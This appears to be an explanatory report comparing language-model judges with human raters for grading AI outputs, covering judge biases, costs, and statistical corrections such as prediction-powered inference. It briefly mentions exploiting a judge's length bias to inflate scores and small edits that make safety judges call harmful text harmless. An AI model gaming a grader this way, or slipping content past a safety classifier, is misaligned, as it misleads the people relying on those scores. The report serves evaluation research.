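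The experts gave each essay one overall grade. If a general rubric is split into parts, the weighted sum of the part scores may not match that grade. An itemised rubric may still be worth using where a record of the failed requirements matters more than a small difference in error.

The more elaborate designs often made grading worse. Rewriting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error on the replies to harmful requests from 9.8% to 43.6%, and the prompt search raised it to 46.9%. Dev and colleagues think the search fitted the artificial examples too closely.

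The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares these judges with older or smaller models that also received the whole rubric in one prompt. The reduction therefore comes from using better models, not from the simple design.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special training. Three administrative assistants graded some of the essays, and three research assistants graded the biology answers. Allowing for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was lower than theirs by three points on the essays and 1.5 points on biology, but only the essay difference was statistically significant. Three people are too few to represent crowdworkers in general, but the result suggests that a model from 2025 could grade essays about as accurately as a careful non-expert.

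### Position, length and self-preference

Model judges' scores also depend on features unrelated to quality. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems including sensitivity to prompt wording, a bias towards long answers and a preference for the judge's own output.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 1.7 points for Llama-4-Scout, and rose by 0.5 points for GPT-4o. Changes in accuracy can understate this bias, because verdicts that switch from right to wrong can offset those that switch from wrong to right. Counting changed verdicts would be a better test. An evaluator can cancel much of the effect by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls to the judge.

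Length bias is harder to remove. In 248 of its 419 disagreements with people, GPT-4o chose the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one. The reverse happened in the other 171. GPT-4o therefore chose the longer answer in 77 more comparisons than people did, or about 6% of all comparisons. The excess was 64 for Gemini and 33 for Llama. A developer could exploit this bias by making a system more verbose, which would raise its score without improving its answers.

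Self-preference can change which system wins. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that model judges give inflated scores to answers from their own model family. The effect is stronger when one model helped produce the other's training data. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers. Under every design, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors as a judge were wrong answers that it accepted. GPT-5.5 made no errors of this kind on the questions where nearly all the judges agreed. This fits self-preference, but Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient with answers from any model, and the experiment had no answers from other models to compare.

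Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models still preferred their own output to better human work.

Using a judge from a company that made none of the tested systems reduces the risk of self-preference. Judges can also be inconsistent in ways that don't favour any particular system, which makes rankings noisier. Jahan and colleagues looked for cases where a judge preferred answer A to B and B to C, but then C to A. GPT-4o did this in 4.7% of their tests, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3%.

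### Whether agreement with people is enough

All of these studies treat human ratings as the standard, but those ratings have biases. GENIE's workers might have given a perfect set of science answers only about 90%, and crowdworkers who saw GPT-2's stories without human-written ones for comparison rated them almost as highly as human stories. A model judge that matched those workers exactly would repeat their mistakes, and a more accurate judge would get a lower agreement score.

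In a broader critique of model judges, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human scores are often not valid in the social-science sense, meaning that they don't reflect the quality they are meant to measure. They say that studies define qualities such as "fluency" vaguely or not at all, and that raters interpret them differently. Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, but this is only one kind of evidence for validity, and it depends on the human scores being valid themselves.

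Their main example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters judged five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as the quality of individual sentences. Three later papers tested model judges against these ratings, but used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100 and showed the judge one or two summaries at a time. One paper gave the judge its own definition of fluency, and another gave none. A high correlation in such a test is hard to interpret because the people and the model were given different tasks.

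Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges confuse separate qualities and apply their own ideas of a criterion despite written instructions. In Gienapp and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o tended to favour the same answer on all seven qualities, which is consistent with this evidence. Other research cited by Chehbouni and colleagues found that small changes to a harmful text led some safety judges to classify it as harmless.

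Vaugrante and Hagendorff defend model judges as "broadly trustworthy in aggregate", and their results support this for short texts and for answers with a known solution. The critique of human ratings also weakens the case for crowdworkers, the main alternative. If crowdworkers misunderstand "fluency", their fluency scores won't be valid, and a model judge's low agreement with them doesn't prove the judge wrong.

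I think the critics are right that correlation with human ratings proves too little, but this is a much smaller problem for some tasks than for others. Whether "gravitation" means the same as "gravity" doesn't depend on how anyone defines quality, so a judge that agrees with careful graders on ARC-DA is probably measuring what it should. People disagree about what makes a long answer better, so for those a researcher can ask graders to point to specific errors, as professional translators do, and then check how many of those errors the judge finds.

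Evaluators have to check a model judge against human scores on the answers they are evaluating, because a judge that works for toxicity ratings may fail on essays. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on generated text in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly compared it with human judgment. If the check reveals a bias, evaluators can use a small set of human ratings to correct the automatic scores.

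A valid score should also predict how useful a system will be, but benchmark scores can miss large differences in usefulness. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from the staff's own work, using the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The index covers different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that its automatic scoring is inaccurate. But anyone using the index to choose between the two models would have had no reason to prefer Claude Fable 5.2 for this kind of work.

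## Cost, turnaround and accuracy compared

### What human ratings cost

Khashabi and colleagues report that grading 800 short items for GENIE, such as ARC-DA answers, cost about $600, or about 75 cents per rating. Grading 300 longer items, such as news summaries, cost about $350, or about $1.17 per rating. GENIE set its rates so that workers earned more than $15 an hour.

Mechanical Turk charged a 20% fee on top of workers' pay, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*. If the $600 included that fee, workers received $500 and spent at most 2.5 minutes on each answer. The fee rose to 40% when ten or more people did the same task, so collecting one rating per answer also avoided the higher fee.

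Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* confirm that the service has since closed, and Prolific, the obvious replacement, charges higher fees. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of 42.857% of participants' pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. The $500 of work would cost a company $714 and a university $667. However, Prolific allows lower pay than GENIE offered. Its *Get expert human feedback, fast* gives a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. At $12 an hour, a university would pay $533 for the same work.

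Human grading can be much cheaper when the grader only has to compare a short answer with a known one. The undergraduates in *Flaw or Artifact?* each checked 3,600 answers in about six hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost 2.5 cents per answer, a thirtieth of GENIE's price.

Specialists are among the most expensive raters. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for cancer doctors and assumes each rating takes five minutes. At that rate, one rating costs $41.67 and 800 cost more than $33,000. Many experts charge far less.

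### What a model judge costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists prices from earlier in 2026 for several models. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, cost $0.20 and $1.25.

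If the instructions, question, gold answers and system's answer total 300 tokens and the judge's reply is 50 tokens, grading with GPT-5.4 costs 0.15 cents per answer.

| Grader | Cost per answer | Cost of 800 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist doctor at $500 an hour | $41.67 | $33,333 |
| GENIE, news summaries | $1.17 | $933 |
| GENIE, short answers | $0.75 | $600 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.0015 | $1.20 |
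| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.00012 | $0.10 |

Long answers and itemised rubrics cost more to grade. If each answer and its rubric take up 2,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 writes 300 in a single reply, grading 800 answers costs $7.60. If the evaluator asks about 20 criteria in separate calls, they have to send each answer 20 times, and the cost rises to $92 even with replies of only 50 tokens.

Lail and Markham tested whether spending more makes a judge more accurate. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a test in which the judge scores four responses from 1 to 10 and must give the best one the highest score. They tried adding one sentence to the judge's prompt about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, and averaging eight scores per response. The table shows costs relative to a single score from GPT-5.4.

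| Judge and method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, added sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, added sentence | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight scores | 71.4% | 0.4 |

A smaller model averaging eight scores beat the larger models at about a quarter of the cost. The benefit of averaging comes partly from the test's rules, though, because a tie for first place counted as an error, and GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of examples with one score but only 4.5% with eight. An evaluator who wants a system's average score has no ties to break, and averaging over hundreds of answers already removes much of the random variation in the judge's scores. The money is then usually better spent on grading more answers once each,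 as it is with human raters. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, but they published their code and reported several techniques that weren't worth the cost.

### An early comparison with prices

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues published one of the first comparisons of automatic and crowdsourced grading to include costs. Their system, SAFE, splits a long answer into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model runs Google searches and decides whether the results support it. The researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with crowdsourced labels that an earlier study had collected for about 16,000 claims.

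SAFE's labels matched the human labels on 72% of claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 of them. SAFE cost 19 cents per answer, compared with $4 for the human labels.

The sample of 100 disagreements is large enough to show that SAFE was usually right when it disagreed with the human labellers, since the 95% confidence interval for how often it was right runs from about 67% to 83%. But the researchers who built SAFE judged which answer was right. The human labellers had also relied on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. The result shows that a cheap automatic process beat one particular human process, partly because it had better access to information.

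### How fast the price is falling

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

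The price of reaching a given test score fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. None of these tests measures grading, so the price of a judge with a given accuracy may be falling faster or more slowly.

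For short answers, further price cuts hardly matter. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the $1.20 run would cost 9 cents next year. That saves $1.11, while the evaluator may have spent hundreds of dollars checking the judge against people. Switching to a cheaper model means repeating that check, which can easily cost more than the switch saves. Lower prices matter more for long answers with many criteria, or for records of AI agents that run to hundreds of pages.

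### Turnaround

Published descriptions of GENIE don't give a typical waiting time. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues say only that grading followed "a fixed, periodic schedule". Since GENIE posted tasks at 10am Pacific time on weekdays, a system uploaded just after 10am on a Friday would have waited three days before anyone began to grade it.

The grading itself was probably much quicker. At 2.5 minutes per answer, 800 answers take 33 hours of work, which 20 people working at once could finish in under two hours. Most of the delay would then come from the schedule, waiting for enough workers to take the tasks, and checking their work.

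An evaluator can send 800 requests to a model judge at once and usually has every score within minutes. A specialist who spends five minutes on each rating needs 67 hours for 800 ratings, which would take a doctor who can spare four hours a week about four months.

This difference also affects how people work. A developer who gets a score in minutes can test each idea before starting on the next, but one who has to wait three days will test only the ideas that already look promising.

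### Costs the price per rating leaves out

GENIE spent $600 on 800 ratings, but 10% of the tasks were test questions, which left 720 useful ratings at 83 cents each. If GENIE also discarded 5.7% of these, the share of workers it removed from the translation evaluation, each remaining rating would cost 88 cents.

GENIE also had costs before the first submission. The experiment that settled its rating scale used 6,480 ratings, which would have cost nearly $4,900 at 75 cents each. Someone also had to write instructions, build the form and prepare a qualification test for each task. GENIE could spread these costs over about 50 submissions, but a researcher running a single study can't. Prolific offers to run a whole study, including quality checks, for a price it sets per project.

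Rejecting bad work takes time too. On Mechanical Turk, an evaluator had 30 days to reject a task before the platform automatically approved it and paid the worker. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, so a mistaken one could keep a careful worker from getting future jobs. Khashabi and colleagues thought that people rather than software should always handle such disputes.

On Prolific, researchers pay a small amount even to participants they screen out. Prolific tells participants that it checks hourly pay against the median time people take, not the researcher's estimate. A researcher who underestimates how long it takes to read an answer may therefore have to pay more than planned.

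Word-overlap metrics also have a hidden cost because they need an answer key. For ARC-DA, five crowdworkers answered each of the roughly 3,900 questions that remained after the first filter. Even at 10 cents each, the answers would cost about $1,950, not counting the in-house reviewers' time.

For a model judge, the largest hidden cost is checking it against people. Suppose an evaluator has people rate 200 answers at 75 cents each to measure how far the judge's average is from theirs. If the judge and a person typically differ by 0.31 on the same answer, this $150 check measures the average difference only to within ±4.3 points. Getting within ±2 points would take about 920 answers and $690, more than a full GENIE evaluation. A judge that follows human ratings more closely is much cheaper to check. If the typical difference is only 0.15, about 220 answers and $160 are enough to get within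 ±2 points.

Unell and colleagues developed Metric Match, a method for checking judges with fewer human ratings. It first has several other models score every answer. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge agrees with the other models about as well as it does on the full set. People rate only that subset. On 15 sets of human ratings, the method needed 32.5% fewer ratings than a random subset to estimate the judge's agreement with people equally well. In a medical example, 25 ratings chosen this way gave as good an estimate as 50 random ones, saving $1,041.67 at $500 an hour.

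The saving is an average over many trials. Metric Match came closer to the true value than a random subset in only about 54% of individual trials. The medical example also uses the agreement measure for which Metric Match reduced error most. Metric Match is worth trying when ratings cost $40 each, but at GENIE's prices, avoiding the same 25 ratings would save about $19.

### When a biased metric beats a small human sample

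An estimate's error combines bias with the luck of the sample. Suppose the true difference between two systems is δ and an evaluator estimates it as *D*. The error, *D* − δ, is the distance from *D* to its own long-run average plus the distance from that average to δ. Squaring this sum and averaging over many samples removes the cross term, because *D* falls above and below its own average equally. That leaves

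$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If human ratings are unbiased, only the variance remains. For two independent samples of *n* answers it is 2σ²/*n*. An automatic metric has a bias *b*, but it can grade so many answers that its variance is close to zero. Human grading is then more accurate when

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} < b^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

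With GENIE's σ of 0.31 and a metric that is off by 3 points on the difference between two systems, crowd ratings are more accurate on average only when *n* is more than 2 × 0.31² / 0.03², or about 214 answers per system. At 75 cents per answer, that costs about $160 per system.

| Metric's error in the difference | Human ratings needed per system | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,922 | $1,440 |
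| 2 points | 481 | $360 |
| 3 points | 214 | $160 |
| 5 points | 77 | $58 |
| 10 points | 20 | $15 |

These break-even points depend on how the evaluator collects the ratings. Grading the same questions for both systems would halve the 214 ratings needed if the two systems' ratings had a correlation of 0.5. If each worker graded ten answers and the design effect was 1.9, the number would rise to about 406. Human bias would also raise it. If careless grading shrank a true ten-point difference to eight, the evaluator would need about 384 ratings to beat a metric that misstates the difference by three points.

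Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, tested this argument on real ratings. They measured how often a metric picked the worse of two translation systems, using 1,324 pairs drawn from 261 systems in the WMT contests of 2016 to 2019. They resampled the data to separate errors caused by small samples from those that would remain with unlimited data.

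BERTScore disagreed with the human verdict on 10.2% of pairs of systems. Running it on more translations would barely help, because even with unlimited data it would still have picked the wrong system on 8.6% of pairs. People needed about 600 ratings per system to do equally well, which would cost $450 at GENIE's price. Even a hypothetical grader who always gave each translation its exact average human score would need 300 ratings per system, because a small sample can by chance contain unusually good or bad translations.

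The metrics did far worse on news summaries. Even with unlimited data, ROUGE would have picked the wrong system in 29.4% of 136 pairs and BERTScore in 33.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure of 600 ratings therefore applies only to those translation systems. Wei and Jia also assumed that the human ratings were unbiased, though many came from crowdworkers, who they acknowledge may be less sensitive to language than professional linguists.

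BERTScore differences were statistically significant in more than half of the pairs where differences in human ratings were not. But a significant difference can be in the wrong direction if the metric is biased. Suppose one system is two points better, but the metric understates its lead by three. With enough answers, the metric will always score the other system higher. People grading 214 answers from each system would pick the better one about 75% of the time. If the true lead is five points, the same metric will always score the better system higher, and people would pick it about 95% of the time.

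### The bias is usually unknown

Comparing systems with an automatic metric works only if the metric's bias is small, and an evaluator needs human ratings to measure that bias. Measuring it for a particular pair of systems usually takes about as many ratings as measuring the difference between them directly, so an evaluator who has those ratings hardly needs the metric.

Past comparisons can help estimate a metric's bias if the new systems resemble the old ones. For the six pairs of UnifiedQA versions that an expert graded for ARC-DA, the difference in F1 differed from the difference in the expert's scores by 1.0 to 3.9 points. A bias of three points is therefore a realistic guess for another version of UnifiedQA, although a point of F1 is not quite equivalent to a point from an expert, and some of these gaps are due to chance.

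The guess would be badly wrong for a different kind of system. On GENIE, ROUGE did not show the 24.5-point gap between the human translation and the weakest model. With an error that large, four human ratings per system would have been more accurate on average than ROUGE on the entire test set. A model judge that favours answers from its own model family causes the same problem when a developer switches to another company's model.

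Wei and Jia suggest that metrics have an advantage when two systems are close in quality. This is true only if the metric's bias is also small for such pairs. The bias is often small for two versions of the same system, since most of the metric's errors affect both alike. But two unrelated systems can be similar in quality and still write very differently, and then the bias may be much larger than the difference in quality.

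### Three uses

For daily development, automatic scores are the sensible default. Grading 20 versions of a system would cost $12,000 at GENIE's price but $24 with GPT-5.4, plus perhaps $150 to check the judge. Because the versions are similar, many of the judge's errors cancel when they are compared. But a developer who keeps whichever version scores highest gradually selects for traits the judge overrates, such as length. Khashabi and colleagues cite research showing that metrics match human ratings less closely once developers optimise for them. A person who read 50 answers from every few versions would notice an obvious problem of this kind, but not a two-point bias.

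Choosing between two systems of similar quality is harder. Reliably detecting a two-point difference takes 3,800 ratings per system, which would cost $5,700 for the pair, and ARC-DA has too few questions for this. An automatic judge can be more accurate than an affordable sample of human ratings if its bias is well below two points, which is plausible for short answers with a known solution but unlikely for essays. If neither method can detect a difference, it is probably small, so the evaluator loses little by choosing the cheaper or faster system.

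A published claim needs human ratings of the systems it concerns, because it often compares models from different companies, where a judge's bias is hardest to predict and readers can't easily check it. Grading two systems on GENIE's scale costs $1,200, which is cheap compared with building most systems, and can detect a difference of about four points. For long or technical answers, the graders also need to know the subject. If the budget covers only 50 specialist ratings, they are too few to rank the systems precisely, but they can still show whether the automatic score is badly wrong.

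## Combining a few human ratings with many automatic scores

An evaluator can use even 50 specialist ratings to detect that an automatic score is badly wrong and to correct it. In prediction-powered inference, people rate a random sample of a system's answers, and an automatic metric scores all the answers. The evaluator measures the average difference between the metric and the human ratings on the sample, then adjusts the metric's overall average by that difference. However biased the metric is, the corrected score estimates the same quantity as the human score, usually with a narrower confidence interval than the human ratings alone.

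### How the correction works

Suppose people rate *L* answers and leave *U* unrated. Let Ȳ<sub>L</sub> be the average human rating of the rated answers, and let F̄<sub>L</sub> and F̄<sub>U</sub> be the metric's averages on the rated and unrated answers. The combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \lambda \bar F_U + (\bar Y_L - \lambda \bar F_L)$$

The weight λ sets how much the metric affects the estimate. The estimate is the ordinary human score when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it is the metric's average score on the unrated answers plus the average difference (human rating minus metric score) on the rated ones.

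For example, suppose people give 200 answers an average score of 78%, and a model judge gives the same answers 84%. On the 1,800 answers that people didn't rate, the judge's average is 82%. The judge scored the human-rated answers six points higher than people did, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 82 − 6 = 76%. The human average of 78% is probably a little high by chance, because the judge scored those answers two points higher than the rest.

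The evaluator chooses at random which answers people rate, so F̄<sub>L</sub> and F̄<sub>U</sub> have the same average over repeated samples. The two terms with λ then cancel on average, and the expected value of the estimate is the true human score for any λ fixed in advance. This fails if people rate only the first 200 answers or the ones that look hardest.

The best λ is the one that minimises the variance. The rated and unrated answers are separate samples, so their variances add up. If σ and σ<sub>F</sub> are the standard deviations of the human ratings and the metric's scores, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

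$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{U} + \frac{\sigma^2 - 2\lambda\rho\sigma\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{L}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho\sigma}{\sigma_F}\cdot\frac{U}{L+U}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}\left(1-\rho^2\frac{U}{L+U}\right)$$

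The factor σ²/L is the variance of the human score alone. The factor in brackets is at most 1, so with the best λ even a useless metric does not increase the variance.

### A worked example

With GENIE's σ of 0.31, the human ratings of the 200 answers alone give a standard error of 0.31/√200, or 2.2 points. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.676. Its square root is 0.82, so adding the judge's scores, including those for the 1,800 unrated answers, lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Without the judge, people would have to rate 200/0.676, or about 296, answers to get the same standard error. Using the judge therefore saves 96 ratings, which would cost $72 at GENIE's price, while grading all 2,000 short answers with GPT-5.4 would cost about $3.

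If the judge's scores are as spread out as the human ones, the best λ is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the estimate is 78 − 0.54 × 2 = 76.9%. Using λ = 1 would give a standard error of 2.1 points and lose most of the benefit. If the correlation were below about 0.56, λ = 1 would make the estimate noisier than using the human ratings alone.

| Correlation with human ratings | Standard error | Equivalent number of human ratings |
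|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 218 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 296 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 472 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 738 |

The share of human ratings saved depends on the square of the metric's correlation with them, so a mediocre metric saves very few. GPT-5.2's choices had a correlation of 0.18 with LMArena votes, which would save about 3% of the votes. Extra unrated answers also soon stop helping much. With a correlation of 0.6 and unlimited unrated answers, 200 human ratings would be as precise as 313 ratings used alone, only 17 more than with 1,800 unrated answers.

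Statisticians have long used this kind of correction, in which the automatic score serves as a control variate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied it to generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a more general method in *Prediction-powered inference*, and a later version, PPI++, added the adjustable λ.

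### Tests on translation

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six sets of translations from the WMT contests of 2022 to 2024. Each set had human scores for 1,098 to 1,955 passages translated by 11 to 17 systems. To estimate the difference between two systems, the researchers replaced *Y* in the formula with the difference between the two human scores for a passage, and *F* with the difference between the two metric scores.

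The full set of human scores served as the truth. Each of 1,000 trials revealed the human scores for 20 to 200 passages and hid them for another 800. One of the metrics was GEMBA, which prompts a language model to grade translations. Intervals based on GEMBA alone were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined human and automatic scores had close to the intended 95% coverage and were consistently narrower than those from human scores alone.

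The combined method was also slightly better than human scores alone at detecting real differences. Used alone, the learned metric MetricX was less likely than human raters to detect some differences, even though it scored 880 passages and they scored only 80. With that much more data, an unbiased metric should have been much more likely to detect them.

Gao and colleagues then compared metrics by how much human rating they save. For a pair of systems, let ρ be the correlation between the human and metric differences. By the variance formula, the metric saves a fraction ρ²U/(L+U) of the human ratings, which is close to ρ² when unrated answers far outnumber rated ones. Their saving ratio is the average of ρ² over all pairs of systems. The table compares the best metric for each set with BLEU, an old metric based on word overlap.

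| Translations | Best metric | Ratings saved | Ratings saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

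These savings are small, since a saving of 15% narrows an interval by only about 8%. Gao and colleagues reported GEMBA results for three sets, on which its versions saved 6% to 9%. The good coverage of the combined intervals therefore came almost entirely from the human scores. BLEU's results also suggest that evaluators in 2018 would have gained little from using the method with the word-overlap metrics they commonly used.

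A metric can rank systems almost perfectly and still do little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. CometKiwi's average scores for the English-to-Chinese systems had a correlation of 0.992 with the human averages, but using the metric reduced the number of ratings needed by only 18.6%. The reduction depends on how well the metric's scores correlate with human ratings across individual passages, and for most metrics this correlation is much weaker than the one between system averages.

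To check the saving ratio, the researchers counted how many human scores each metric saved in reaching 80% power. Across metrics, these counts correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, so the ratio is a good guide to which metric to use. However, the percentage saved for a particular pair of systems can differ considerably from the average.

### Grading the same questions

Metrics are more useful for scoring one system than for comparing two. Averaged over all metrics, the correlation with human scores across the six sets was 0.27 to 0.43 for a single system, but 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between systems. Part of the single-system correlation arises because some passages are hard for both systems, and this shared difficulty cancels when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. For a single system's score, which is what GENIE reports, squaring the best metrics' average correlations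 implies that roughly 16% to 32% fewer human ratings are needed.

An evaluator comparing two systems should still have people grade both on the same questions. In translation, grading different passages for each system raised the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% for English to Chinese and 167% for English to Russian, where the evaluator would need about 2.7 times as many human ratings to compensate. Using the same passages mattered far more for Russian than adding a metric, since the best metric saved only 13.5% of the ratings.

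### Too few ratings

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the best λ from the same ratings that go into the score. With few ratings, the estimate partly fits their random errors, which makes the calculated confidence interval too narrow.

Gao and colleagues measured how often the combined method gives false alarms by simulating two equally good systems, so that any significant difference was a false alarm. They used a one-sided test that should give false alarms 5% of the time. With 20 human ratings, 800 unrated items and a correlation of 0.7, the combined method gave false alarms 10.4% of the time for normally distributed scores, and 12.3% when extreme differences were more common. The same test on human ratings alone gave them never more than 5.9% of the time. When the researchers supplied the true variances and correlation, the combined method's rate fell to between 4% and 5%, so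 most of the excess false alarms came from estimating those values.

A permutation test avoids most of this error. The program first subtracts the metric's average difference from each metric difference, so that a bias towards one system doesn't affect the test. It then randomly reverses the sign of the differences for about half of the items, as if the two systems had swapped places, and recalculates λ and the estimate. After 1,000 repetitions, it counts how many produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the simulations, this gave false alarms about 5% of the time, even with 20 ratings. The test assumes that differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it is slightly less likely to detect a real difference.

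Another option is to take λ from an earlier evaluation of similar systems. The new ratings then don't affect the choice of λ, so the estimate stays unbiased, though a poorly chosen λ could make it less precise.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

If grades are only right or wrong, the evaluator can instead correct for the judge's two error rates, as Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did for their classifier of machine-written summaries. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a system's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share

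$$a = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{a+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 76% of a system's answers, the system's estimated accuracy is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 80%.

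The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by *J* magnifies every error in the measured rates. A one-point error in the acceptance rate changes the result by 1.4 points when *J* = 0.7 and by 10 points when *J* = 0.1.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than the prediction-powered estimate, even with λ = 1, unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as prediction-powered ones. They also proved that for yes-or-no labels no other standard method has a lower variance than the prediction-powered estimate with the best λ.

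The researchers then compared the methods on LMArena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models (414 to 494 votes per pair), using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They revealed a random 10% of the votes, estimated Claude's win rate with an interval meant to have 90% coverage, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Method | Average interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | not given | from 0% to nearly 100% |
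| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 35 to 44 points | slightly above 90% |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 27 to 30 points | about 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. Chen and colleagues didn't compare these methods with using the revealed votes alone. For 41 to 49 votes, the ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, which is slightly narrower than the best combined one. The experiment therefore shows that the Rogan–Gladen method works badly with weak judges, but not that adding a judge was worthwhile. There was little to gain from adding one, because *J* was only 0.14 in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, and never above 0.46.

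The Rogan–Gladen formula does not apply directly to rating scales like GENIE's. Prediction-powered inference does, but using a single λ assumes that human ratings rise linearly with the judge's scores. A judge might instead use "agree" for both good and mediocre answers. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, replacing each level of the judge's scale with the average human rating at that level narrowed the intervals when the relationship was not linear. This method needs enough human ratings at every level, which can be hard to get for levels the judge rarely uses.

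### Reusing a correction for another system

With the Rogan–Gladen method, an evaluator can use human ratings of one system's answers to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity, then apply the same two numbers to the next system without paying for more ratings. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs human ratings for each system.

Reusing the judge's error rates from one system to correct another's score is safe only if those rates are the same for both systems. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both. It rejects 80% of the first system's wrong answers but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second system is more persuasive. It then accepts 76% of the first system's answers and 80% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on the first system gives 80% and 85.7%, so the correction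 increases a false difference of 4 points to 5.7.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found much larger errors of this kind. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
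|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
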